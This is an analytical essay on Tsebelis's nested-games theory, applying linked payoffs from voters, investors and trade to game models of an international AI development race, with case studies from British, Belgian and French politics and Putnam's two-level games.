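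Finding a second arena is therefore not enough, since almost every actor has one. The Communist leaders had a party to manage too, but its discipline left them free to do what worked best in the electoral college. A chief executive whose shareholders cannot remove him might have similar freedom, but one who needs to raise money next month probably does not.

Müller (2009), in *Representação política*, applies the idea to the study of legislatures. He argues that analysts who look only at a parliament's internal rules overlook outside influences on its members, such as the wish to be reelected. The Portuguese term he uses for nested games, *jogos ocultos* ("hidden games"), is a little misleading, because the missing arena may be in full view, as it was in Finland, where everyone knew that the Socialist party had activists and factions.

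### Why not one large game?

In principle, an analyst could avoid the problem by writing down every player in every arena, with all their options, and solving the result as one game. Tsebelis notes that if the actor and the observer both did this, they could not disagree about the best choice. He rejects the idea because it is impossible in practice.

The number of possible outcomes grows very quickly as players are added. A race between two governments with two moves each has four. Adding five companies, two legislatures and three groups of investors, also with two moves each, makes 12 players and 4,096 outcomes. Since every player needs a payoff for every outcome, the analyst would have to supply 49,152 numbers for a single round, even before anybody tries to change the rules.

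Tsebelis simplifies the analysis by modeling only the game in the principal arena and letting its payoffs vary with conditions in other arenas. The anger of Socialist activists is then subtracted from what the leaders gain by withdrawing Fagerholm, so there is no need to model each activist. A large enough change in payoffs can turn one kind of game into another, such as a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The mathematics requires only high-school algebra. The outcome can also depend on whether the players can communicate and whether they play repeatedly.

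The shortcut works best when conditions in the linked arena stay fairly stable during the main game, which they did not in Finland. Lagerspetz found that bargaining within parties and between them could affect each other, and that some preferences depended on who else held them. The Conservatives could not support Kekkonen partly because the Communists did, and Paasikivi became less acceptable to the Communists because the Conservatives had proposed him. An analysis that fixed each party's payoffs in advance would miss these reactions. A model of the AI race that treated investors' enthusiasm as constant could have the same flaw if that enthusiasm rose or fell with each rival's launch.

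### Changing the rules

Tsebelis calls the second kind of nested game *institutional design*. The actor tries to change the rules to gain an option that did not exist before, so an observer may judge the existing options correctly and still be surprised. Suppose a developer expects governments to consult only leading developers when they write safety rules, and therefore builds a model that it considers dangerous. An observer who compares only "build" and "hold back" under today's rules would miss the reason.

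Tsebelis sorts institutions by who benefits from them. *Efficient* institutions serve all or almost all of the actors. *Redistributive* institutions serve one coalition at the expense of another, and are of two types. *Consolidating* institutions protect those who are already winning, while *new deal* institutions split existing coalitions and turn losers into winners. He complains that most theorists see only part of this range. Economists mainly treat institutions as efficient, and Marxists treat them as redistributive.

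In the AI race, an inspection system that let every developer slow down without fear of being overtaken would be efficient. A licensing rule that only the largest developers could afford to follow would be consolidating. A new deal might come about if smaller developers won over one of the leaders and together obtained rules that favored them. People will often disagree about which type a rule is. The sponsors of a licensing rule may sincerely believe that it protects everyone, while a startup that cannot afford the license sees it as protecting incumbents.

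Tsebelis admits that he treats institutional design less rigorously than games in multiple arenas. He offers a full theory of games in multiple arenas and tests its implications, but for institutions he provides mainly a typology and examples. Changing the rules involves political innovation, and if a theory could list every possible innovation beforehand, there would be nothing left to invent. The political scientist William Riker considered such innovation an art whose laws cannot be known. Tsebelis leaves open whether they are unknowable or just unknown.

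Rules last, so an actor choosing them has to weigh future gains as well as present ones, without knowing what the future will bring. Tsebelis thinks what actors know about the future strongly affects which type of institution they choose. A party that is sure it will keep winning has a reason to want rules that favor winners, while one that cannot tell where it will stand in ten years might prefer rules that everyone can tolerate.

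The Finnish election also shows that the two halves of this idea, new options and new rules, don't always occur together. Bringing in Paasikivi gave the electors an option that an observer of the first ballot might not have considered, but the rules already allowed it. The Socialists' unanimity requirement changed a rule within their own party, but its purpose was to make an option harder to use. Tsebelis describes institutional design as a way to gain options, but an actor can sometimes gain more by visibly giving one up, as a driver does in a game of chicken by throwing away the steering wheel.

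### Best for whom?

Tsebelis calls a choice optimal if it best serves the actor's own goals across all arenas, whether or not it is good for the country, the company or the world. If he is right about the Finnish Socialists, their leaders chose well for themselves and still helped to elect a president they had wanted to stop. He also describes activists in the British Labour party who replaced a moderate member of parliament even though their party could lose the seat as a result.

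Whether a move is rational therefore depends largely on who the actor is. Lagerspetz had trouble identifying the actor even with detailed memoirs, because it was sometimes a whole party, sometimes a faction, and sometimes one person. The AI race poses the same difficulty. Launching a model early might be the best choice for a chief executive whose job is at risk but a bad one for the company. It would then be wrong to say that the company chose rationally, even though its chief executive did.

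The theory also requires the outside benefit to be larger than what the actor loses in the principal arena, and that loss could be very large if the actor takes the danger of AI seriously. Suppose a president thinks a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as winning the next election would be good. If the president thinks approving a project adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is ten times the value of winning, so even certain victory could not make up for it. If the president thinks the project adds only a thousandth of a percentage point, the expected loss is a hundredth of the value of winning, and a small improvement in the polls might be enough. An explanation based on voters or investors therefore fits best when the actor believes that the race as a whole is very dangerous but that its own next step adds little to the danger.

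## How gains in a linked arena change the race

Fairly simple algebra can show whether a president's gain at the polls outweighs the danger of one more AI project. Tsebelis lets the payoffs vary in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, the stag hunt and deadlock, and the same method works on models of the AI race.

### Adding a linked payoff

In the RAND example with a shared harm of 3 units, each country gets 6 if both hold back (R), 5 if it accelerates alone (T), 3 if both accelerate (P) and 1 if it holds back alone (S). These payoffs make the game a stag hunt. Suppose accelerating also brings a government votes or donations. This gain is the *linked payoff*, *d*, measured in the same units as the race payoffs. The government collects *d* whenever it accelerates, whatever its rival does, so T becomes 5 + *d* and P becomes 3 + *d*. The one-round model of Abraham and colleagues does not include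 *d*. The values of *d* used here are illustrations, not estimates.

| *d* | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| 1.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 1 | Deadlock |

When *d* is below 1, the game is still a stag hunt. Between 1 and 3, it is a prisoner's dilemma, because T is higher than R and a government does better by accelerating even if it is certain its rival will hold back. Above 3, P is higher than R too, so neither government wants an agreement to stop.

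Take *d* = 1.5. An observer who sees only the race compares 5 with 6 and concludes that accelerating against a cautious rival leaves the government 1 unit worse off. The government also counts *d*, so it compares 6.5 with 6 and sees a gain of 0.5.

A linked payoff too small to change the game still makes restraint harder. A government should hold back only if it puts the chance that its rival will also hold back above (2 + *d*)/3. This threshold is 67 percent with no linked payoff, 83 percent when *d* is 0.5 and 97 percent when *d* is 0.9.

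Both turning points depend on *c*, the size of the shared harm. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when *d* exceeds *c* minus the gain from speed (here 3 − 2), and a deadlock when *d* exceeds *c*. If *c* were 20, the turning points would be 18 and 20, and the game would remain a stag hunt after a modest gain with voters. If *c* were 1, the race would already be a prisoner's dilemma, and the government would accelerate even without a linked payoff. *d* could then explain only why the two sides had no interest in a treaty.

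A linked payoff does more to explain a move that helps the rival. The chip sale described earlier lowered the selling government's payoff in the race by 0.4 units, and nothing else in the race made up for that loss. If grateful chip companies gave the government benefits worth more than 0.4 units, the sale would be its best choice, again ignoring any extra danger from a faster rival.

### One player's linked arena is enough

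If only the first country has a linked payoff of 1.5, it has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs while the second still has stag-hunt payoffs, and both accelerate. The first country ends up with 4.5 and the second with 3, whereas mutual caution would have given each 6. The second country loses twice as much as the first, even though the linked arena isn't its own.

The second country was responding only to the race, not to voters or investors, but a linked arena explains how its rival behaved.

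Suspicion can have the same effect, even if the first country has no linked payoff. Suppose the second country is sure that an ordinary rival would hold back, but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that this one has a linked payoff above 1. It then expects restraint with a probability of only 60 percent, which is below the two thirds it needs, so it should accelerate.

The second country might instead try to pay the first to hold back. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, discusses changing payoffs as a way to make cooperation more likely, and here a small change is enough. If the second country paid the first 0.75 units on condition that both held back, the first would get 6.75 from restraint and 6.5 from cheating, while the second would get 5.25 from restraint and 5 from cheating. Any payment between 0.5 and 1 would work. But once *d* reaches 2, the first country would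 need at least 1 unit to hold back, and if the second had to pay that much, it would do no worse by cheating.

In chicken, a one-sided linked payoff helps the player who has it. The payoffs in the earlier example were 7 for T, 6 for R, 3 for S and 2 for P. Adding 1.5 to the first country's payoffs for accelerating raises its P to 3.5, above its S, so it no longer has any reason to yield. The second country still does, so it yields and gets 3 instead of 2, while the first gets 8.5. A leader who can truthfully tell a rival "my voters won't let me stop" therefore has a bargaining advantage in chicken, but in a stag hunt the same constraint prevents the outcome that both sides wanted.

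### When the race repeats

One threat that can sustain restraint in a repeated race is the *grim trigger* strategy: each player holds back until somebody accelerates, and after that both accelerate forever. Whether the threat works depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It runs from 0 for a player who cares only about the present to 1 for one who cares equally about every round. Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, give the condition for lasting restraint:

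R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The first inequality compares the value of holding back forever (left side) with the value of cheating once and then racing forever (right side). With the RAND payoffs and a linked payoff, the condition becomes δ ≥ (*d* − 1)/2.

The patience required rises from 0.25 when *d* is 1.5 to 0.75 when *d* is 2.5. At 1.5, cheating gains 0.5 units once and loses 1.5 in every later round. At 2.5, it gains 1.5 once and loses only 0.5 in every later round. The linked payoff makes cheating more tempting and the punishment milder, because a government that has fallen back into a race still collects its votes or donations.

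This calculation assumes that the same round can recur indefinitely with the same payoffs, but a race to AGI ends when AGI arrives. In the many-round version of the RAND model, *d* fits naturally among the returns that countries earn before then. Suppose that each government collects a small linked payoff in every round in which it accelerates, doesn't discount the future, and answers any acceleration by accelerating permanently. Mutual restraint then lasts only if the total linked payoff a government expects to collect before AGI arrives is below 3 − 2*h*, where *h* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round.

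If *h* is 10 percent, the limit is 2.8 units. It falls to 2 if *h* is 50 percent, and to 1 if AGI is certain to arrive in the next round, as in the game with no repetition. The limit falls because retaliation has less time to do harm when AGI is closer. Restraint can also fail when AGI is far off, because small gains add up. If *h* is 1 percent, an average of 99 rounds come before AGI, so a linked payoff of just over 0.03 units per round is enough to end restraint.

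Retaliation can also fail because companies may earn more when both race than when both are safe. Two experimental studies, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), use a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Each earns 1 per round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe, while a lone unsafe company earns 2.4 and its safe rival 0.6. Because the "punishment" is better than the reward, the grim-trigger condition based on these payoffs alone would require a discount factor of 3.5, which is impossible. The incentive to be safe comes from the end of the game, which stops at random. A company that finishes ahead faces a risk that grows with the number of its own unsafe rounds. A company that finishes behind escapes this risk but gets no share of the final prize.

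### How much danger a linked payoff can outweigh

The RAND model combines the probability and the severity of disaster in one number, *c*. Roussel and colleagues separate them, which makes it easier to see how much danger a linked payoff can offset. Suppose racing also brings a linked payoff of 0.1, a tenth of the payoff from a safe win.

With equal states, *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, this raises the threshold for how bad a catastrophe must be before a state will pause. The threshold rises from about 1.6 to about 2.4 if the rival pauses, and from about 8.9 to 12.5 if the rival races. A state that considers catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good could therefore have kept to a mutual pause before, but will now race whatever its rival does.

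The second threshold moves further because pausing reduces the chance of catastrophe less when the rival is racing. If the rival pauses, a state that also pauses removes a 12.3 percent chance of catastrophe. It gives up 0.1 by pausing, so catastrophe has to be worse by 0.1/0.123, or about 0.8, to offset that loss. If the rival races, pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 2.7 percentage points, so catastrophe has to be worse by about 3.65 to offset the same loss.

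In general, the threshold rises by the linked payoff divided by the amount of risk that restraint would remove. If a leader thinks that pausing would remove only a tenth of a percentage point of risk, a linked payoff of 0.1 means that catastrophe would have to be worse by another 100 safe wins before the leader would pause.

### When the linked arena punishes speed

Linked payoffs can be negative. Voters might turn against a government that hurried, insurers might charge a reckless developer more, and partners might stop sharing data with it. Abraham and colleagues mention that faster development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress. They treat this as reducing the advantage of coming first, but if the backlash also lost a government votes, the lost votes would be a negative *d*.

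In the RAND stag hunt, a government does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above two thirds. A penalty of 1 unit for accelerating lowers that threshold to one third, and a penalty above 2 makes holding back the best choice whatever the rival does. Penalizing only one country that much can be enough to make both hold back. The second country knows that the first will hold back, and it gets 6 by holding back too and only 5 by accelerating alone.

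The effect of voters insisting on caution depends on the rival country's preferences. With a shared harm of 1 unit, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A rival that faces no penalty for racing gets 7 by racing against a cautious country and 6 by holding back, so it races, and the cautious country gets 3. People who favor strict rules at home and people who fear them may therefore agree about how the rules would affect their own developers and disagree only about which game the other country is playing.

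The effect is similar in the Roussel model, where a penalty of 0.1 for racing lowers one threshold from about 1.6 to about 0.8 and the other from about 8.9 to about 5.2.

Some linked arenas penalize falling behind but don't otherwise reward speed. Investors might accept a slower company as long as its competitors were slow too. In the RAND example, an outside penalty of 1.5 for holding back alone would lower S from 1 to −0.5 and leave the other payoffs unchanged. The trust required would rise from 67 to 78 percent, but the game would remain a stag hunt however large the penalty, because R would still be higher than T. A pause that covered everyone would satisfy these investors but not those who pay for speed itself, and the two kinds may be hard to tell apart while everyone is racing.

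### When the same rivals meet in several arenas

So far, the people in the linked arena have been outsiders to the race, such as voters. But rivals often face each other in several arenas at once, which can help them cooperate. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) studies firms that compete in more than one market, where a firm that cuts its prices in one market may face retaliation in all of them. Such cooperation means higher prices for customers, but the same reasoning applies to any kind of restraint.

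Linking arenas helps sustain cooperation when one has more enforcement power than it needs. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives an example with two firms. They can keep prices high in one market if their discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5. In another, where the effective discount factor is δ², they need a δ of at least 0.707. If cheating in either market ends cooperation in both, they can keep prices high in both when δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires a δ of only about 0.618. Linking gains the firms nothing when the markets are identical and the firms can observe everything that matters, because neither market has spare enforcement power.

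A trade agreement could help enforce restraint in the AI race in the same way. In the repeated race with *d* = 2.5, a government that cheats gains 1.5 units once and loses 0.5 in each later round. Suppose the two governments also have a trade agreement, and that breaking it gains 0.5 once and loses 1.5 in each later round. Separately, restraint in the race requires a discount factor of at least 0.75, and the trade agreement requires at least 0.25. If a breach of either one ends both, a government that cheats will do so in both at once, gaining 2 units and then losing 2 per round, so sustaining both requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. Governments with a discount factor of 0.6 can therefore sustain restraint in the race only by linking it to trade.

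Linking can also do harm. If the governments' discount factor were 0.4, the trade agreement would survive alone but collapse if linked to the race. Montez and colleagues make this point in general terms and note that a casual reader of the earlier literature might miss it.

In laboratory experiments, people benefit less from linked games than the theory predicts. In *Multigame Contact*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2024) had people play two repeated prisoner's dilemmas, one easy and one hard, with either the same partner or different partners. Having the same partner did not raise cooperation overall, but it increased both cooperation in both games at once and defection in both at once. The test was narrow in one respect, because cooperation in the hard game alone needed a discount factor of 0.52, according to the online appendix, and the treatment in which linking should have helped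 used 0.5. Players may not notice such a small difference.

A later experiment that linked a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt is more discouraging for AI. In *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2025) found that playing both games with the same partner could reduce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and coordination in the stag hunt. Many players punished a breach only in the game where it occurred, which was too weak to deter cheating. Others occasionally punished across games, which destabilized both.

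Computer simulations have produced more favorable results. *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* (Donahue, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) simulated players who copied successful strategies and sometimes tried new ones. Linking two games raised cooperation from 37.5 to 64.4 percent in the harder game and from 74.1 to 87.2 percent in the easier one. The simulated players had a very large number of trials to learn from. Two governments in a single AI race would have far fewer, so the laboratory results are probably the better guide.

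Mistakes are another danger of linking arenas. Thomas describes two markets, each with a one-in-four chance of a slump that firms cannot distinguish from cheating. The probability that cooperation survives in at least one market is 15/16 if the firms keep the markets separate, but 9/16 if a slump in either ends cooperation in both. Governments that tied trade to AI restraint would run a similar risk each time an inspector misread the purpose of a data center.

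### What a single number leaves out

Adding *d* to the payoffs of the race assumes that a gain in one arena is worth the same however the actor is doing in the others. But a developer about to run out of money may value a new investment far more than a rich developer does, so its *d* would shrink as its position in the race improved. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* considers firms that value each extra unit of profit less than the last, a tendency encouraged by taxes, managers' incentives and imperfect financial markets. Contact across markets always makes collusion easier for such firms, and can let them collude in every market even when they otherwise couldn't in any.

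The linked payoff may also depend on what the rival does. Investors might pay 1.5 units for a lead over a cautious competitor and nothing for keeping up with a fast one. T would then be 6.5 and P stay at 3. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the patience needed for restraint falls from 0.25 to about 0.14, because investors stop paying for cheating once the rival speeds up too.

Measuring *d* is even harder, because there is no agreed rate for converting votes or share prices into units of national advantage or catastrophe. The same gain is also easy to count twice. In the *Cooperating against Catastrophe* model, firms earn profits from AI once they deploy it, so those profits are already payoffs of the race. *d* should include only what investors or others add beyond those profits.

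An observer can't infer *d* from the decision to accelerate either. In the RAND stag hunt, a government with no linked payoff will accelerate if it thinks its rival has a 60 percent chance of showing restraint. A government that trusts its rival completely will also accelerate if its linked payoff is 1.5.

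## What the approach has explained outside AI

An observer can't tell from a decision to accelerate what linked payoff lies behind it, so a fair test needs cases where that payoff rises and falls for reasons the observer can see independently. Tsebelis took his cases from Britain, Belgium and France, and chose them to differ as much as possible in actors and subject matter so that local custom could not easily explain what they had in common. The French evidence was by far the strongest.

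### Labour activists and their members of parliament

In July 1975 the local Labour party in Newham North-East, in London, refused to renominate its member of parliament, the cabinet minister Reginald Prentice, for the next election. By 1979 he had joined the Conservatives and moved to a safe seat, and he became a minister under Margaret Thatcher. His replacement in Newham gave up the nomination just before the 1979 election because the activists thought he was not left-wing enough either. Tsebelis begins his chapter "Why Do British Labour Party Activists Commit Political Suicide?" with this story. Krimpedia's *Nested Games* reproduces the chapter's title and opening.

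Labour activists who drop a sitting MP risk giving the seat to the Conservatives, whom they like much less than any Labour moderate. Sometimes Labour lost the seat. An observer who watches only the contest between the parties will think the activists have hurt themselves for nothing.

Tsebelis argues that the Labour activists were building a reputation for toughness. In his account, the principal arena is the relationship between activists and their MP, which continues from one parliament to the next. The linked arena is the competition between Labour and the Conservatives. Activists take the electoral risk once and benefit each time an MP moves left for fear of the same treatment.

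Dropping a moderate MP is riskier for Labour activists in a marginal seat than in a safe one. Suppose they value holding the seat at 10 units, and a more left-wing MP and a tough reputation at 1 unit together. In a safe seat, dropping the MP might lower Labour's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. That is an expected loss of 0.2 units, less than the 1 unit they gain, so they should go ahead. In a marginal seat, it might lower the chance by 30 points, and the expected loss of 3 units means they should keep the moderate.

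Quinn, in *Organisational Reform in the British Labour Party Since 1983*, sets out the moves in Tsebelis's game. The MP decides whether to be moderate or radical. The local party's general committee, which Tsebelis assumes is left-wing, then keeps or drops the MP, and Labour's National Executive Committee confirms or vetoes that decision. A committee that expects a veto has no reason to drop anyone, so the MP can safely be moderate. Tsebelis therefore expects committees to drop moderates mostly when the left controls the executive and is likely to confirm the decision. He also expects them to choose left-wing candidates mostly in safe seats, whichever party holds them, because the choice is unlikely to affect the result there.

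If the threat of deselection works, activists will rarely need to carry it out. Tsebelis therefore argues that earlier scholars were wrong to measure the power of local parties by counting disputes over reselection. He has a point, but it makes his theory harder to test, because deselections would be rare whether every MP obeyed the activists or the activists were too weak to try. After Labour made reselection contests compulsory, only eight MPs lost their nominations before the 1983 general election, though several more might have lost theirs if they had not already left for the new Social Democratic Party.

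MPs' fears are better evidence. Quinn reports that after the 1983 defeat, MPs besieged the new leader, Neil Kinnock, with worries about a cull of moderates.

Quinn considers the model useful as a rough approximation but thinks it exaggerates the executive's veto. From 1974 the executive's policy was to hear appeals from dropped MPs only on procedural grounds, and this became a formal rule in 1978. It could still intervene. When the Birkenhead party dropped Frank Field in 1989, an inquiry found no irregularities, but the executive ordered a new ballot because six local members supported Militant, a far-left group. Field won narrowly. But such inquiries take time, and compulsory reselection could have produced dozens of disputes at once. Quinn therefore thinks compulsory reselection mattered a great deal, whereas Tsebelis thinks the unions' move to the left in the 1970s mattered more.

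The activists may also have had enough reason to act without trying to build a reputation. In Quinn's history, most activists were moderate until the 1960s and deferred to their MPs. During the 1970s, many older working-class members left, and young, university-educated radicals took over the shrunken local parties. People who care far more about socialism than about holding one seat will drop a moderate MP for that reason alone. Newham fits this account as well as it fits Tsebelis's, since its activists also rejected the replacement.

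Marginal seats should help distinguish between the two accounts. Activists who didn't care about winning would drop moderates as readily there as anywhere else, while the activists Tsebelis describes would be more reluctant to. Quinn agrees that MPs in marginal seats should be more centrist on average, but adds that there are usually many exceptions.

*Party Leadership Selection in Parliamentary Democracies* (So, 2012) offers another reason why parties sometimes choose unpopular people, in this case as leaders. Party members who want a more extreme leader can threaten to stop campaigning. The moderates who choose the leader may then give in, because a popular leader without volunteers could do worse than an unpopular one with them. The study reports that interviews with 72 members of parliament in Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden support this model, which doesn't require anyone to have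 a reputation for toughness.

### Belgian leaders who started conflicts

Belgium's two main communities are the Dutch-speaking Flemings and the French-speaking Walloons. One school of political scientists calls such countries *consociational democracies* and holds that deep divisions need not make them unstable if the leaders on each side are willing to compromise. Others emphasize package deals, in which each community gives way on the issues it cares about less. Belgian leaders, however, started conflicts and built special institutions to contain them. Tsebelis points out that if either school were right, leaders would have no reason to start conflicts and no need for such institutions.

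Tsebelis (1990), in *Elite Interaction and Constitution Building in Consociational Democracies*, argues that leaders and their followers see different games. Leaders see a game of chicken, in which a breakdown is the worst outcome. Their followers may see a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, in which giving way is worse than a breakdown. A leader who needs votes has to combine the two sets of payoffs, and the result depends on how much weight the followers' payoffs get.

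In a simple example, each outcome has a score from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the followers see a deadlock.

| Weight on followers | R (both compromise) | T (stand firm alone) | P (both stand firm) | S (compromise alone) | Leader's game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Chicken |
| 25% | 2.75 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Chicken |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 75% | 2.25 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | Deadlock |

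The leaders' game changes when the weight they give their followers passes one third, and again when it passes two thirds. A leader who gives followers half the weight does best to stand firm whatever the other leader does, even though both leaders would still prefer a compromise. If the followers saw a prisoner's dilemma instead, the leaders' game would remain chicken until the followers had more than half the weight.

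Leaders can therefore be accommodating at one time and combative at another without changing their views. They would probably start more conflicts when voters matter more to them, such as shortly before an election. The weights can also differ between the two sides, so one leader may stand firm while the other still has reason to yield.

Tsebelis uses this framework to explain the calculations and failure of the negotiators of the Egmont Pact of 1977, an attempt to settle the status of Brussels. Of the eleven prominent Belgian conflicts and reforms between 1960 and 1989 that Jans (2001) lists in *Leveled domestic polities*, only Egmont did not end in an outcome both communities accepted.

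Jans attributes this record of compromise to the structure of the government, without reference to followers. The two communities had equal representation in the government and decided by unanimity. If they could not agree, the government fell, and every party faced a policy vacuum and probably an election. Canadian governments could often act alone, so negotiators had less reason to settle, and almost none of the Canadian conflicts Jans lists ended in agreement.

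This account supports half of Tsebelis's argument. If a breakdown is the worst outcome for every leader, the leaders are playing chicken, as he says. But the severe consequences of failure don't explain why they failed over Egmont. Pressure from followers could explain it, but one failure among eleven cases is too little evidence to show that it did. Comparing conflicts that began near elections with conflicts that began long before them would be a much better test.

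Carter, in *Complexity as a Shock Absorber*, cites some support for the link between arenas. According to the political scientist Joseph Rudolph, each party's moves in the debate over Belgium's constitution tended to reflect what it thought would help it in elections. Even so, Carter regards nested games as "a useful metaphor" for the limits on leaders more than a way to calculate their choices. One reason he gives is that a move may look poor in the short run but produce the best result later, so an analyst would need to know how far ahead each leader was looking.

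### French allies who withheld their votes

French parliamentary elections have two rounds. Allied parties compete in the first, and the weaker partner is then supposed to withdraw and send its voters to the stronger one. In 1978 the Communists and Socialists were allied on the left, and the Gaullists and Giscardians on the right. Pollsters and commentators had expected big gains for the left, but the governing parties kept 290 seats and the left won 201, as reported in The New Republic's *No New Bedfellows*.

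*France A Precarious Balance*, a commentary in The Harvard Crimson, put much of the blame on the Communists, arguing that they had "powerfully helped the regime" and left their Socialist allies as victims. Tsebelis asks more generally why any party would let the rival coalition win a seat that its own partner could have taken.

The usual explanation relied on ideological distance. Communist voters should support a Socialist in the second round because the alternative is further to the right. Socialist voters should be less reliable, since they may feel no closer to the Communists than to the right. The parties of the right are closer together, so they should transfer votes to each other more easily. But Tsebelis notes that all four parties transferred votes in some places and not in others, and the distance between two national parties can't easily account for such local differences.

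George Tsebelis's article *Nested Games* (1988), which shares its title with his later book, examines the balance of forces in each constituency. Coalition partners play one game with each other and a second game, as a team, against the rival coalition. The theory predicts how well partners cooperate from the relative sizes of the two coalitions and of the partners within each.

The intuition is that an ally's votes matter most where they can decide the seat, and that partners of similar size have more reason to fear each other. Suppose the Communists would gain 4 units if a Socialist won instead of a conservative, but would lose 1 unit by helping a local competitor. In a close contest, where their votes raise the Socialist's chance by 50 percentage points, their expected gain is 2 units, which exceeds the loss, so they should transfer their votes. In a one-sided contest, where their votes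 add only 5 points, the expected gain is 0.2 units and they should not. If the partners were so evenly matched that the Communists lost 3 units by helping the Socialist, they would withhold their votes even in the close contest.

Tsebelis tested the theory on the constituency results of 1978, leaving out the overseas territories. The parties' relative sizes predicted how well votes transferred, and all four parties behaved in line with the theory. This is the best evidence in the book, because the linked payoff varied from one constituency to the next while the parties and the national campaign stayed the same. Party sizes are also public, so an analyst can measure them without asking why anyone transferred their vote.

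Tsebelis writes that one could argue the game is chicken or a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma, and that his predictions would still hold. He does assume, however, that partners can adjust to each other's behavior over time.

Tsebelis acknowledges that constituency totals cannot show how individual voters moved between rounds. Suppose that a Socialist wins 15,000 votes and a Communist 10,000 in the first round, and the Socialist then wins 25,000 in the second. Every Communist voter may have switched to the Socialist, or 2,000 of them may have stayed at home while 2,000 people who had not voted in the first round replaced them. Tsebelis doubts that hidden movements of this kind were large in such a polarized election. He compares each party's behavior across different places rather than comparing the parties directly, because one more seat may have been worth more to the Communists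 than to the Socialists.

Parties also behaved differently depending on whether the electorate could see the game. One plausible reason is that voters can punish a party for deserting its ally only if they notice. When studying a linked arena, it therefore matters whether the people in it can observe the move.

Later work suggests that rankings matter as well as size. Granzier, Pons and Tricaud (2019), in *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects*, compared French candidates who finished narrowly ahead of a rival in the first round with those who finished narrowly behind. Candidates who came first were more likely both to stay in the race and to win, and the effect was larger for second place over third. This was partly because allied parties used the ranking to agree on who should withdraw. Partners who finish almost level have nearly equal strength, so size can't explain which of them withdraws.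 They seem to use the ranking because they need a simple rule that both can accept.

*No hard feelings?* (Willis and Indridason, 2025) extends Tsebelis's analysis to elections from 1958 to 2012 and derives further hypotheses from it. The paper focuses on the temptation to attack an ally before the first round. An attack may win a party more votes in that round, but the ally's offended supporters may then refuse to help it in the second. The simple example leaves out this limit on party leaders, who can ask voters to transfer their support but cannot make them do it.

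Tsebelis ends each case study by discussing the rules of the game. He classifies Labour's reforms as new deal institutions, Belgium's methods of containing conflict as efficient, and the institutions that successive winning coalitions adopted in France as consolidating. These examples illustrate his categories but do not test them in the way he uses the French vote transfers to test his theory of multiple arenas.

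### Leaders who bargain abroad and at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) developed a related idea, the *two-level game*, for relations between states. A national leader sits at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with the legislators, parties, agencies and interest groups whose support the leader needs at home.

Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. In each country, a powerful minority already wanted the apparent concession for domestic reasons but could not get it adopted without outside pressure. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, publicly resisted a stimulus that he privately favored. American negotiators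 invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports.

The central concept is the *win-set*, the set of possible international agreements that would win a yes-or-no vote at home. The "vote" need not be formal. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty, and a labor union can defeat an agreement by refusing to cooperate with it.

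Two leaders can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose two states are negotiating a limit on missile interceptors. One state's legislature would approve any limit of 40 or more, and the other's ruling party would approve any limit of 60 or less. The negotiators can then settle anywhere from 40 to 60. If the legislature raises its minimum to 55, only limits from 55 to 60 remain, and the first state gets something closer to what its legislators want. If it raises the minimum to 65, no agreement is possible.

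A small win-set is both an advantage and a danger in bargaining, just as voters who won't let a leader stop can be both in a race.

Putnam also distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In *voluntary defection*, a government cheats because it benefits from cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In *involuntary defection*, a leader wants to keep the promise but cannot get it approved. A rival may struggle to tell them apart, especially since a leader who has decided to cheat can blame the legislature. The two problems need different remedies, because a penalty for cheating may not enable a leader who has lost a vote at home to keep the promise.

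Tsebelis and Putnam were working on similar problems at about the same time, and *Elite Interaction and Constitution Building in Consociational Democracies* lists Putnam's article among its references. In Putnam's model, domestic politics determines which agreements can survive, and he initially assumes that negotiators have no preferences of their own. In Tsebelis's model, by contrast, another arena changes how much each move is worth to the actor, so the model also applies when nobody is negotiating an agreement. For example, a government that builds a weapon on its own initiative has no treaty to ratify, but it may still gain or lose votes.

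Putnam also pays more attention than Tsebelis to how domestic and international politics influence each other. At the Bonn summit, pressure from abroad changed who won the arguments at home. Tsebelis's method would miss much of this because it takes the linked arena as given. Putnam admits that his two tables are a metaphor and that solving such games mathematically would be hard.

### The Sentinel missile defense

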